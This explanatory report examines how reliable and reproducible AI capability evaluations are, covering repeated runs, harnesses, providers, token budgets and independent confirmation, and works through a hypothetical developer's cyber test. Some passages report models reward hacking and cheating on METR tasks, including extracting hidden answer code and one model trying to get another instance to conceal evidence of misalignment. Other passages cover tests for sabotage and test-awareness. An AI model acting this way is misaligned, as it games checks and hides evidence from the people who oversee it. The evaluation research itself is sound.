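Government institutes from several countries tried this in a 2025 joint exercise on testing AI agents, which included two sets of cyber tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that the uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then leveled off, and that ten attempts were not significantly better than five. This fits Miller's example, where going from five attempts to ten lowers the wider standard error only from 3.4 points to 3.2.

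However, the models were often inconsistent on individual puzzles, which the average does not show. InterCode, one of the two sets, has 79 hacking puzzles. Seah and colleagues found that one model had mixed results on 45 of them (57%), solving each on some attempts and failing it on others. The other model had mixed results on 39 (49%). With a single attempt at each puzzle, chance would therefore have affected the result on about half of them. METR saw a similar pattern with GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

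This matters for safety because an attacker can often try again. On SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview in one harness solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. The 52.9% figure is the relevant one for a claim about an attacker who can easily retry. Five attempts may also be too few to find rare successes, even when they are enough to estimate the average well.

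Measuring consistency itself takes more attempts. Mustahsan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a model's results came from differences between questions rather than between attempts at the same question. Their estimates settled after 8 to 16 attempts on structured tasks, but needed at least 32 on complex reasoning. On the hardest level of GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, differences between attempts accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4o's results and about 37% in GPT-5's. The number of attempts needed may therefore differ between models.

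Repeated runs are most valuable when the claim compares two models. Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so subtracting their scores task by task removes much of the variation between tasks. The remaining variation is mostly noise between attempts, which averaging can reduce. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, a difference between two models must be about 11 points to be statistically significant if the evaluator uses single attempts and treats the scores as unrelated. Comparing task by task and averaging repeated attempts lowers that estimate to 2 to 4 points. Small differences still take many runs to confirm. With the median noise in the SWE-bench experiment, a reliable test for a 2-point improvement takes about nine full runs of each model, and a 1-point improvement takes 36.

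### What NIST recommends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on these statistics, AI 800-3, in February 2026. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the guidance, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on a test's fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. These correspond to the two standard errors in the table above. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

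NIST argues that evaluators should say which accuracy they mean, choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions, but it does not prescribe one formula or a number of repeats. It demonstrates one option, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. NIST applied this to the results of 22 models on three benchmarks and got narrower confidence intervals than with simple averaging, though the method required more assumptions. The estimated difficulties can also help identify faulty questions, so a good analysis of repeated runs can sometimes hint at an error that is not visible in the score alone.

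For a safety claim, generalized accuracy is normally the relevant measure, because the concern is attacks on real systems rather than on the test. But it covers only questions similar to those in the test. Test developers choose tasks they can build and score rather than a random sample of the world's computer systems, and no standard error accounts for the difference.

Larkfield is in a worse position because it has only one network. However often it repeats the test, it can't estimate how much the model's success varies between networks. Ten more failures would lower the upper limit on the model's success rate from 26% to 14% at the usual confidence level, but only for this network, harness and budget. That drop would look like progress in a system card even though the passwords would still be disappearing.

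### A stable error in METR's results

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 shows how an error can persist when a test is repeated. METR does not develop AI models, but a tester that repeats its own test is in the same position whoever employs it. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR measures how long human experts take on each task, fits a curve relating this time to the model's chance of success, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. According to OpenAI, successes that came from reward hacking raised the estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 6 hours to roughly 13.

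METR's normal procedure already includes six independent runs of every task. More runs would have given the model more opportunities to exploit the same weaknesses, and the estimate would have settled more firmly around 13 hours. Reading the transcripts corrected the estimate. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people review the flagged runs before METR finalizes the scores.

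A later case was too severe for such a correction. In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended on how it counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
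|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Both of the other estimates fall outside the interval for the first treatment. A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty that remains after a scoring rule is chosen, so a reader who saw only one row could not have learned from its interval how much the estimate depended on the rule. More attempts would narrow the intervals without showing which rule is right. METR concluded that none of the figures was a robust measurement, and judged the model's abilities partly from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

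A company that overlooks reward hacking will overstate its model's capability, which at least errs on the side of caution. Larkfield's error understates capability, and reviewers who read only the successes would never find it. Abbas and colleagues have a useful rule that when a model fails every task in a small agent test, contributors must read the logs and make sure that the failures don't come from an obvious fixable problem. An engineer who did this at Larkfield might notice the missing passwords in an afternoon, but would probably miss the dead server because the model never got that far.

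### Cases at the edge of the definition

If a colleague from another Larkfield team reruns the code, it is still a self-rerun. The tier depends on what the two tests share, and the colleague works for the same company and uses the same tasks, harness and grader. This is better than a rerun by the original engineer, though, because a newcomer may discover that the test depends on an undocumented manual step. If the colleague replaces the harness, the check moves to the second tier. If the colleague designs a new test from scratch, the method is new but the company still pays for and controls the work, so it is not independent confirmation either.

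An AI agent that reruns the test for Larkfield doesn't change the tier either. The agent makes the test easier to repeat and can read far more logs than a person can. But it may also repair something, such as a broken tool, and report a new score without making clear that the test has changed. Larkfield would need a record of every change before it could call the result a rerun. Running the agent on the model under test, or on a closely related one, creates a further problem. METR mentions that the incidents OpenAI shared with it included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. A company that has seen a model behave this way should not rely on that model to confirm its own safety results.

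The hardest case is running an old test on a new model. Larkfield may use the same command and code, but this is not a rerun because the model is different. The test may have changed as well. If Larkfield published its tasks, or a paper about them, the text could have entered the new model's training data, and the model may then know the answers or recognize the situation as a test.

How much harm this does depends on the claim. Known answers raise a capability score, so Larkfield would overestimate the danger. A test of behavior can instead give false reassurance. Suppose the old model lied to its operators in a published scenario and the new one behaves honestly. The new model may be more honest, or it may have read that the scenario is a test of honesty, and rerunning the test would give the same result either way. Larkfield can run the old checkpoint again to check that the code and servers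 still give the old score. To find out whether the new model has improved, it needs a scenario that the model can't have read about.

OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible, and checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. Private tasks are harder to share, and Abbas and colleagues complained in 2025 that there was no standard way to give others access without risking a leak. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes one route that NIST has since started to offer. In a program announced in July 2026, outside researchers can contribute test data, and NIST runs leading models on it without giving the developers access to the data.

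## The second tier: the same test in a different environment

A second-environment rerun keeps the same checkpoint, tasks, scoring rule and usually the same grader, but changes at least one of the conditions around the model: the harness, the machines that run the tasks, the provider that serves the model, the token budget or the operator. A new operator means a different organization, since a colleague who repeats the test unchanged is still doing a self-rerun.

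Which errors come to light depends on which condition changes:

| What changes | Errors this can expose |
|---|---|
| Harness | lost notes, missing tools, poor prompts, answers that leak to the model |
| Machines | memory limits that stop programs, missing software, short time limits |
| Model-serving provider | cut-off responses, ignored settings, connection errors that count as failures |
| Token budget | attempts that ended too early |
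| Operator | undocumented manual steps, mistaken settings |

Running a test in a different environment does not fix flaws in its design. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, are broken. Those tasks are still broken when another team runs the test with a better harness on faster machines.

Outsiders can, however, find faults in how a task fits its environment. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a test in which models work by typing commands into a computer, revised 28 of its tasks in May 2026. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that many of the fixes began with user feedback, and that several tasks no model had solved turned out to be solvable. Larkfield's dead server would also remain a problem for anyone who ran the tasks elsewhere. But if testers with different harnesses all stopped at step ten, they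 would have good reason to inspect that step.

### METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

METR has published results from before and after such a change. In January 2026, METR (2026) released new time-horizon estimates after moving from Vivaria, its in-house evaluation software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. At the same time, it revised its task set, which grew from 170 to 228 tasks. Some estimates changed substantially, with GPT-5's time horizon rising from 138 to 214 minutes and that of one GPT-4 version falling from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

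These figures alone can't show whether the software or the tasks were responsible. METR therefore compared five models in both frameworks on the old tasks only:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
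| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

All five Inspect estimates fall within the Vivaria confidence intervals, but as METR acknowledges, those intervals are too wide to show whether the two environments agree. They account for the variation from drawing a new set of tasks, but both environments used the same tasks. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 104 to 1,285 minutes, and any Inspect estimate in that range would have counted as agreement.

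Comparing scores task by task is a stricter check. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, which METR takes as evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the harness and its prompts. METR reports no such result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, despite the 34% change, probably because a few long tasks can shift a strong model's time horizon without changing its average score much. On the revised tasks, each of the three models that METR ran in both frameworks had nearly the same time horizon in both; o3's was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. METR concluded that most of the movement in its published estimates came from the new tasks and random noise, and only a small share from the software.

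Changing frameworks did not reveal the regularization mistake that METR corrected in March, because results from both frameworks went through the same faulty analysis. The results could therefore agree while the estimates for strong models were too high. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, more than the gap between the frameworks for o3 or Claude Opus 4.5. The choice of tasks mattered even more for Claude Opus 4.6. Leaving out the 34 publicly available tasks cut its time horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

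Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR changed the test again in a November update, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks.

### Harnesses and providers

In February, METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, their developers' own coding products, and compared the results with those from its general-purpose harnesses. When METR resampled the data, Claude Code outperformed the general-purpose harness in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did so in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

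Elsewhere the harness matters much more. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports differences of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) finds that on the public SWE-bench leaderboard, the same model's scores in different harnesses typically span 15.6 percentage points, compared with 5.4 points when teams submitted the same pairing of model and harness more than once. The teams also differed in skill and effort, so the harness may not account for the whole gap. METR probably found a smaller effect because it chooses a suitable harness for each model on a small set of practice tasks, and so was comparing one good harness with another.

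Two runs of a test can also produce the same total score but different results on individual tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on the CORE-Bench test in each of two harnesses, yet the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. An evaluator who compared only the totals would have missed these differences, though chance may explain some of them.

Adding tasks, which is usually a better use of money than repeating attempts, can't make up for testing in too few harnesses. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed 22 tests of AI agents to see how reliably they rank models. With unlimited tasks, their formula for reliability becomes

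reliability = *M* / (*M* + *H*/*h*)

where *M* is the variance between models, *H* is the variance that arises because some models suit some harnesses better than others, and *h* is the number of harnesses. If *H* is as large as *M*, one harness gives a reliability of 0.5 however many tasks there are, and four harnesses give 0.8. In their data, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. This applies to claims that compare models. For a claim about the most a model can do, one excellent harness is worth more than four average ones.

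Scores on simple question-and-answer tests depend less on the implementation. Epoch AI found that four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, word the prompt differently and use default temperatures from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much.

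The choice of provider caused more trouble. Epoch AI ran several open models through different companies' servers, keeping everything else constant. Some providers returned empty or truncated answers, some had lower length limits than they advertised, and some refused requests because of heavy traffic. On Amazon Bedrock, gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels of reasoning effort because the setting never reached the model. Providers served a newer model noticeably worse than an established one, and new models are the ones evaluators are most often in a hurry to test. Nearly all of these faults lower scores, so on a test of dangerous capabilities they make a model look safer than it is.

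### Machines

Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own computing cluster and got scores that did not match the public leaderboard. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that up to 6% of tasks failed because of cluster errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's cluster shut down any task that exceeded this amount, even briefly, whereas the leaderboard's machines allowed brief overruns.

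Anthropic then ran the test at six levels of resources with the same model, harness and tasks. Three of them show the pattern:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | no significant change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra resources up to three times the recommended amount prevented crashes but did not measurably raise the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that amount, the model could solve tasks by methods that the limits had ruled out, such as installing large software packages. Anthropic attributes its mismatch with the leaderboard to the strict limit, but it also says the leaderboard's tolerance is similar to the range in which scores barely moved, and this discrepancy remains unexplained.

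The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends skepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their configurations. For a claim about cyberattacks, the more relevant comparison is with the machines an attacker would use, which may have none of these limits.

### Token budgets

The token budget is the easiest condition to change, and it can greatly affect results in cyber tests. OpenAI cites AISI's tests on simulated networks, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

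Shorter cyber tasks show the same pattern. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, here the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, this horizon rises from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. If a developer had set its danger threshold at eight hours, the token budget alone would determine whether these models exceeded it.

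AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit for some estimates because it makes models easier to compare, though AISI acknowledges that the limit is low. The lower limit is reasonable for tracking a trend, but not for claiming that a model is safe. A large developer can afford a higher one. An attempt at AISI's 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 70 such tasks would cost around $3,500.

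Larger token budgets don't help everywhere. AISI found that every model's score on HealthBench leveled off within the usual budget. It suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an attack. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, and the model's time horizon barely changed.

A bigger budget can also change the test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one version, the software reported to the model whether each answer was correct and stopped at the first success. Compared with a test that accepts a single answer, this changes the scoring rule as well as the budget, because the model can succeed without identifying which of its answers is correct. An attacker trying to break into a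 network usually finds out whether each try worked, so the feedback is realistic for a cyber claim. In medicine, a model may get no such feedback before its advice does harm.

### How to read a disagreement

Two results can differ by chance. In an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by as much as 6 points, so both sides need several runs before they look for a cause. If the difference is too large to be chance, the likely explanations are a software fault, a result that really depends on the conditions, or an original claim that was too broad.

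Suppose an outside firm reruns Larkfield's test and the model gets past step nine. If the firm's harness differs only in keeping the passwords, which Larkfield's harness deleted by mistake, a software fault caused the difference, and Larkfield should repair its harness and discard its result. If the firm instead used the same harness with 100 million tokens, both results may be correct, because the model's performance depends on the budget. Larkfield's score is still valid for 10 million tokens, but it does not support Larkfield's claim that the model is below the danger threshold, because an attacker can buy more tokens. Larkfield must narrow or withdraw that claim.

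Faults and real dependence can be hard to separate. One useful test is whether the people the claim is about would face the same condition. An attacker would not choose a harness that loses passwords, but might well have a limited budget. Anthropic's experiment shows both effects on a single scale. Crashes from momentary peaks in memory are a fault, while the gains from unlimited memory are real dependence, since they show that the model does better with more resources.

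Averaging the two results would be a mistake when the claim is that a model *cannot* do something, because one genuine success refutes that claim. But a new harness can introduce its own errors. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a harness for a customer-service test that leaked data to the model and invalidated the results.

### How to find the cause

Verifiers should start with the checks that take the least work, first comparing settings, then exchanging logs, and only then running new tests. The same order works when two institutes disagree about a model.

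The two sides should list and compare their settings: the checkpoint, reasoning effort, temperature, tools, budget, time and memory limits, provider, and exact versions of the tasks and grader. The checkpoint is easy to overlook. In AISI's first published evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview failed on the industrial network, one of the institute's two simulated networks. McFadyen and colleagues mention that AISI later tested a newer checkpoint with the same name, which solved both. Someone who compared the two results by model name alone could have spent weeks looking for a difference in harness or budget.

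Published reports seldom contain enough detail for this step. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a shared database of evaluation results in which model providers identified the platform serving their model only 2% of the time and disclosed settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time. It also says that scores on nominally identical tests can differ by 20 percentage points. In one case, researchers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, found only after a long investigation that two conflicting scores for a Llama model came from different harnesses.

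Both sides should exchange logs, look at the tasks on which their results differ most, and record whether each failed attempt ended in a wrong answer, a refusal, a crash, a connection error or an exhausted budget. When METR compared harnesses, it read transcripts of tasks on which Codex or Claude Code did much worse, and found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. The new harness formatted answers slightly differently, which exposed an error in code that was supposed to stay the same between the two environments. Automated log analysis also uncovered the leak in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*.

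**Change one factor at a time.** If the logs don't settle the matter, one side can adopt the other's settings one by one, as Anthropic did when it varied only the resource limits. This can fail when two factors matter only in combination. Suppose that Larkfield's model needs both its notes and 50 million tokens to reach step ten:

| | 10 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Harness deletes notes | step 9 | step 9 |
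| Harness keeps notes | step 9 | step 10 |

If each changed one factor at a time, Larkfield, starting from the top left, would conclude that neither factor matters, while the outside firm, starting from the bottom right, would find that both do. Testing every combination of five such factors would reveal this kind of interaction but takes 32 set-ups. Changing one factor at a time from both starting points would also reveal it and takes only 12, including the two original set-ups.

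### Three cases at the boundary

*An outsider runs the lab's code on outside machines.* This belongs to the second tier because the operator and machines change but the tasks, harness and grader do not. It can expose a memory limit or an undocumented step in the lab's set-up, but Larkfield's passwords would still vanish. The rerun is weaker if the outsider reaches the model through the lab's own servers, because the outside machines then run only the tasks and harness, and any fault in how the lab serves the model remains.

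*An outsider runs outside tests on the lab's machines.* The tasks, harness and grader are new, so this belongs to the third tier as long as the machines could not have caused the original error. If they could have, the check is not independent for that error. For example, a cluster with a strict memory limit will stop programs that exceed it, whoever wrote the test. The assessor can determine whether the machines are a problem by running a few tasks elsewhere or checking the logs for crashes. A shared harness would be a more serious problem than shared machines. OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex. This protects against weak elicitation, but if an outsider used only Codex, any weakness in it would affect their results as well as OpenAI's.

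*The lab runs an outsider's published test.* Anthropic's use of Terminal-Bench is an example. If the outsider has already tested the same checkpoint, the lab's run belongs to the second tier, with the lab as the new operator, and a mismatch can reveal a fault in either run. If nobody has, the lab's score is a first measurement and confirms nothing yet. A lab may also cite such a score to support a claim it first based on an in-house test. The method is then different, but this falls short of the third tier, which requires a separate body, because the lab still chooses the harness, the budget and which runs to report. Using a published test also risks contamination.

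## The third tier: testing the claim by an independent method

In independent confirmation, the assessor starts from the developer's claim instead of rerunning the developer's test, and doesn't need to know how that test worked.

Confirming that the assessor is a separate body is usually easy. Designing a test that shares no source of error with the developer's is harder, because any two tests share at least the model. A test is therefore independent only with respect to particular errors. For example, it can avoid a flaw in Larkfield's tasks and still be affected by a flaw in the developer's harness.

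The notation for bias makes this precise. Let *c* be the part of the bias that both methods have because of what they share, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the parts that are peculiar to each:

*b*₁ = *c* + *d*₁ and *b*₂ = *c* + *d*₂

The difference between the two results then contains *b*₁ − *b*₂ = *d*₁ − *d*₂, and *c* has dropped out.

Take Larkfield's set of cyber tasks, where the model's true score is 60, the danger threshold is 55, and Larkfield's method underestimates the score by 12 points. Suppose 8 of those points come from the harness and 4 from the tasks. An assessor writes better tasks, which lower the score by only 1 point, but borrows the harness. Leaving noise aside, Larkfield gets 48 and the assessor gets 51. The better tasks aren't enough to bring the score above the threshold, and the gap between the two results is small enough to be mistaken for chance variation. If the assessor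 had also written a harness that lost only 2 points, the score would have been 57, above the threshold.

### Checking an assessment or testing a claim

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, makes a similar distinction in its report on third-party assessments, which sorts them into three functions:

- *Confirmation* examines the developer's own assessment. Outsiders may rerun its tests, review whether those tests measure the right thing, or trace the reasoning from the results to the safety conclusion.
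- *Robustness* tests the safety claim by different methods, which the outsiders choose. It includes attacks on the safeguards like those a malicious user might try.
- *Supplementation* lends the developer outside expertise or staff for its internal assessments.

The Forum's "confirmation" therefore includes second-environment reruns, and independent confirmation falls under its "robustness". A developer that reports outside "confirmation" of a result could mean either a rerun or independent confirmation. The Forum's "robustness" is also slightly broader than the third tier because it allows open-ended testing by the developer's own employees if they are sufficiently independent of the original team.

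Reviews of documents don't belong to any tier, because nobody runs the model, but they can catch errors that every rerun would repeat. One of the Forum's examples is a test of knowledge about pathogens that measures general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. The Forum also warns against treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, and a reviewer could make that criticism of Larkfield's claim from the documents alone. The Forum acknowledges, though, that a review of methods misses faults that appear only when the test runs. Larkfield's documents presumably describe a harness that keeps its notes and a server that responds, so a reviewer wouldn't learn from them if either failed during the test.

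The Forum suggests that checking the developer's assessment may be enough for models far from a danger threshold, and that models near or past one might also need testing by other methods. This saves scarce expert time, but it is partly circular. The developer's own test is often the main evidence of how far the model is from the threshold, so if that test badly understates the danger, the model may never get the independent test that would have exposed the problem. Larkfield's model, for example, stopped at step nine of 20, which looks well short of a takeover.

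Supplementation can also weaken independence later. Suppose a security expert helps Larkfield design its test and then joins the outside body that assesses the claim. Even if that body writes entirely new code, it may build a network around the same ideas of how an attack proceeds.

### What two tests can share

**Tasks.** An evaluation that reuses another's tasks inherits their flaws and omissions. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts devised the attacks, but OpenAI supplied the malicious queries that the attacks were meant to get answered. Sharing the queries did little to weaken the result, because the experts succeeded. One working attack refutes a claim that the safeguards withstand expert attackers, and OpenAI could hardly object that its own queries were unfair.

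If the experts had failed, the source of the queries would have mattered much more. Any type of misuse OpenAI had overlooked would have been missing from its list, and AISI's failure would have given no information about it. Developers still have good reason to supply such lists, since they show what the safeguards are supposed to block. An assessor can use the developer's queries, add others, and report the two sets of results separately.

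AISI has also studied whether models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants inside an AI company. It built the software that ran the simulated sessions (the scaffold) on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, whose Claude models were among those tested. AISI found no confirmed sabotage.

In Petri, one AI model plays the user and simulates the results of the tested model's actions. If those simulations have a recognizable style, the tested model might realize it is being tested and behave well, whether Anthropic or AISI is using the tool. Claude models might be especially likely to recognize the style, because Anthropic uses Petri in its own safety testing. AISI added software to make the sessions resemble real coding work, then found that the models couldn't reliably tell them from real sessions. Testing directly for an error that a shared tool might introduce is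 a sensible approach when the tool would be hard to replace.

An assessor who writes new questions but keeps the developer's grading rubric can repeat the developer's errors. Suppose the rubric for a chemistry test gives no credit unless an answer contains every step of a procedure. Both the developer's test and the assessor's will fail a model that gets nine steps out of ten, although a trained chemist could supply the missing one. Both tests will therefore understate how useful the model is to such a chemist. Using a different AI grader may not solve the problem, since AI graders can make the same mistakes.

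**Analysis choices** include which runs to discard and how to count refusals or cheating. The rule for counting cheating changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol by a large factor, so two assessors using completely different tasks could agree on a low figure just because both counted cheating as failure.

Assessors share the danger threshold with the developer more often than any other analysis choice. An assessor who asks whether a model meets OpenAI's Critical level has to use OpenAI's definition of Critical. If that definition sets the bar too high, the assessor can correctly agree that a dangerous model is below it. The assessor can reduce this problem by reporting what the model did in enough detail for readers to apply a different threshold.

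Two teams that share no equipment can still share an error if both know what answer to expect. In a 1974 speech, Richard Feynman gave the example of Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron, which was slightly too low because Millikan had used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, later physicists' values rose only gradually to the correct one, because physicists looked for a mistake when they got a number well above Millikan's and didn't look as hard when they got one close to his.

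AI evaluators face the same temptation. An assessor who knows that Larkfield's model failed has little incentive to read the logs when it fails again. If the model had succeeded, the same assessor would have searched them for a leaked password. The Frontier Model Forum proposes giving outside attackers a list of known vulnerabilities so that they don't duplicate work. This is an efficient way to find new vulnerabilities, but it also influences where the attackers look. When the aim is to confirm a claim, assessors can write down their method and criteria for success before they see the developer's results.

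### Which version of the model

Unlike the other elements, the checkpoint should be the same in two tests of a claim, because otherwise their results are about different models. It also has to be the checkpoint the claim is about, and developers often change a model between testing and release.

OpenAI's o3 is the best-known case. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public version and got about 10%. Chance can't explain the gap, because the standard error of the difference would be less than 4 points even if OpenAI used the early version of the test, which had only 180 problems.

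Epoch AI suggested that the gap might have come from a stronger internal harness or more computing power at OpenAI, or from the differences between the two sets of problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on a set of visual puzzles, said that the released o3 was also a different model, tuned for chat and use in products. Because so many things changed at once, nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much each contributed to the gap.

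Both OpenAI and Epoch AI used FrontierMath, so this was a second-environment rerun, but a completely new test would have had the same problem. For a safety claim, it matters whether the released model is stronger or weaker than the one tested. The December version of o3 appears to have been stronger than the public one, so anyone who used the December score to judge the public model's danger would have been too cautious. It would be worse if an assessor found an early checkpoint harmless and the developer then trained it further and released it under the same name.

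The name "GPT-6.2 Astra" also covers more than one version of the model. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version with its cyber safeguards off from November 10 to 13, 2026. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards and reserves a more permissive version for approved security professionals. AISI therefore tested neither of the versions OpenAI offers to customers.

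An assessor can look for changes by repeating a few tasks on the released model. The tasks have to be harmless, because the released model may refuse to attack a network. A difference in scores larger than the usual noise would be evidence that the model had changed. Matching scores would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, since further training can affect one ability and leave others alone.

### AISI's test of the Astra models

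AISI's December 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra is a good example of independent confirmation. OpenAI rates both models Critical for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach this level by exploiting unknown flaws in many real systems, or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI's evidence included ExploitBench, which tests attacks on known flaws. AISI instead tested whether the models could take over a whole network.

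The network, Zero Energy, simulates the IT systems of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin, AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months. In AISI's earlier simulated networks, the designers had left a weak route for the model to find. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes Zero Energy as having no such route.

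This makes the test more realistic, but it also means there is no answer key. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether they lacked the skill or whether the network had no way in. The successes settled that:

| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
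| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

AISI excluded a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run because an unrelated infrastructure fault ended it early. Counting that run as a failure would still give the model 11 successes in 12 runs. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so its true success rate on this network is at least 78%, at the 95% confidence level. AISI also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen before in its simulated networks. This behavior is direct evidence for the "novel" part of OpenAI's definition.

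Thesis9 reports that a misconfiguration by AISI gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. The models had no login credentials, but they started in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. AISI disclosed the mistake and plans to run separate tests in the next version, one starting outside the network and one starting from a foothold inside it.

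The error narrows what the result supports. The models showed that they can get from a foothold to control of the network, but not that they can get in from outside, so the evidence is weaker for the part of OpenAI's definition that requires an end-to-end attack. AISI still concludes that its results support the Critical rating. That is reasonable, since real attackers often get a foothold by other means, such as a stolen password, but it depends on a judgment about what "end-to-end" should mean.

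The case also shows that an independent method introduces its own errors. Larkfield's faults hid an ability, while AISI's fault may have exaggerated one. If OpenAI had used AISI's network for its own test, both tests would have included the head start, and their agreement would have concealed it.

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether the models would escape detection. It is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in but also less to search.

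In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the AI security company Irregular tested one of the same models by different methods. In its tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. This suggests that the newer model got much better at attacking but no better at evasion, so a defended network might have held out longer than Zero Energy did.

Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In AISI's tests, the same model took over a hardened network in every completed run. Both findings can be right if Irregular's "fully hardened" targets were harder than Zero Energy, or if the head start explains the different results. A failure under Irregular's conditions also doesn't disprove a success under AISI's. But OpenAI's definition of Critical uses the word "hardened" without specifying a degree,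 so the two assessors could agree on everything the model did and still disagree about whether it is Critical.

Irregular's short tasks also separated the models much less clearly than AISI's network did. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on Irregular's tests of network attacks, compared with 100% for GPT-6 Astra. On Zero Energy, Astra succeeded in every attempt and Sol in none. An assessor who had used only Irregular's tests might have concluded that little had changed, because scores already close to 100% leave little room to show improvement.

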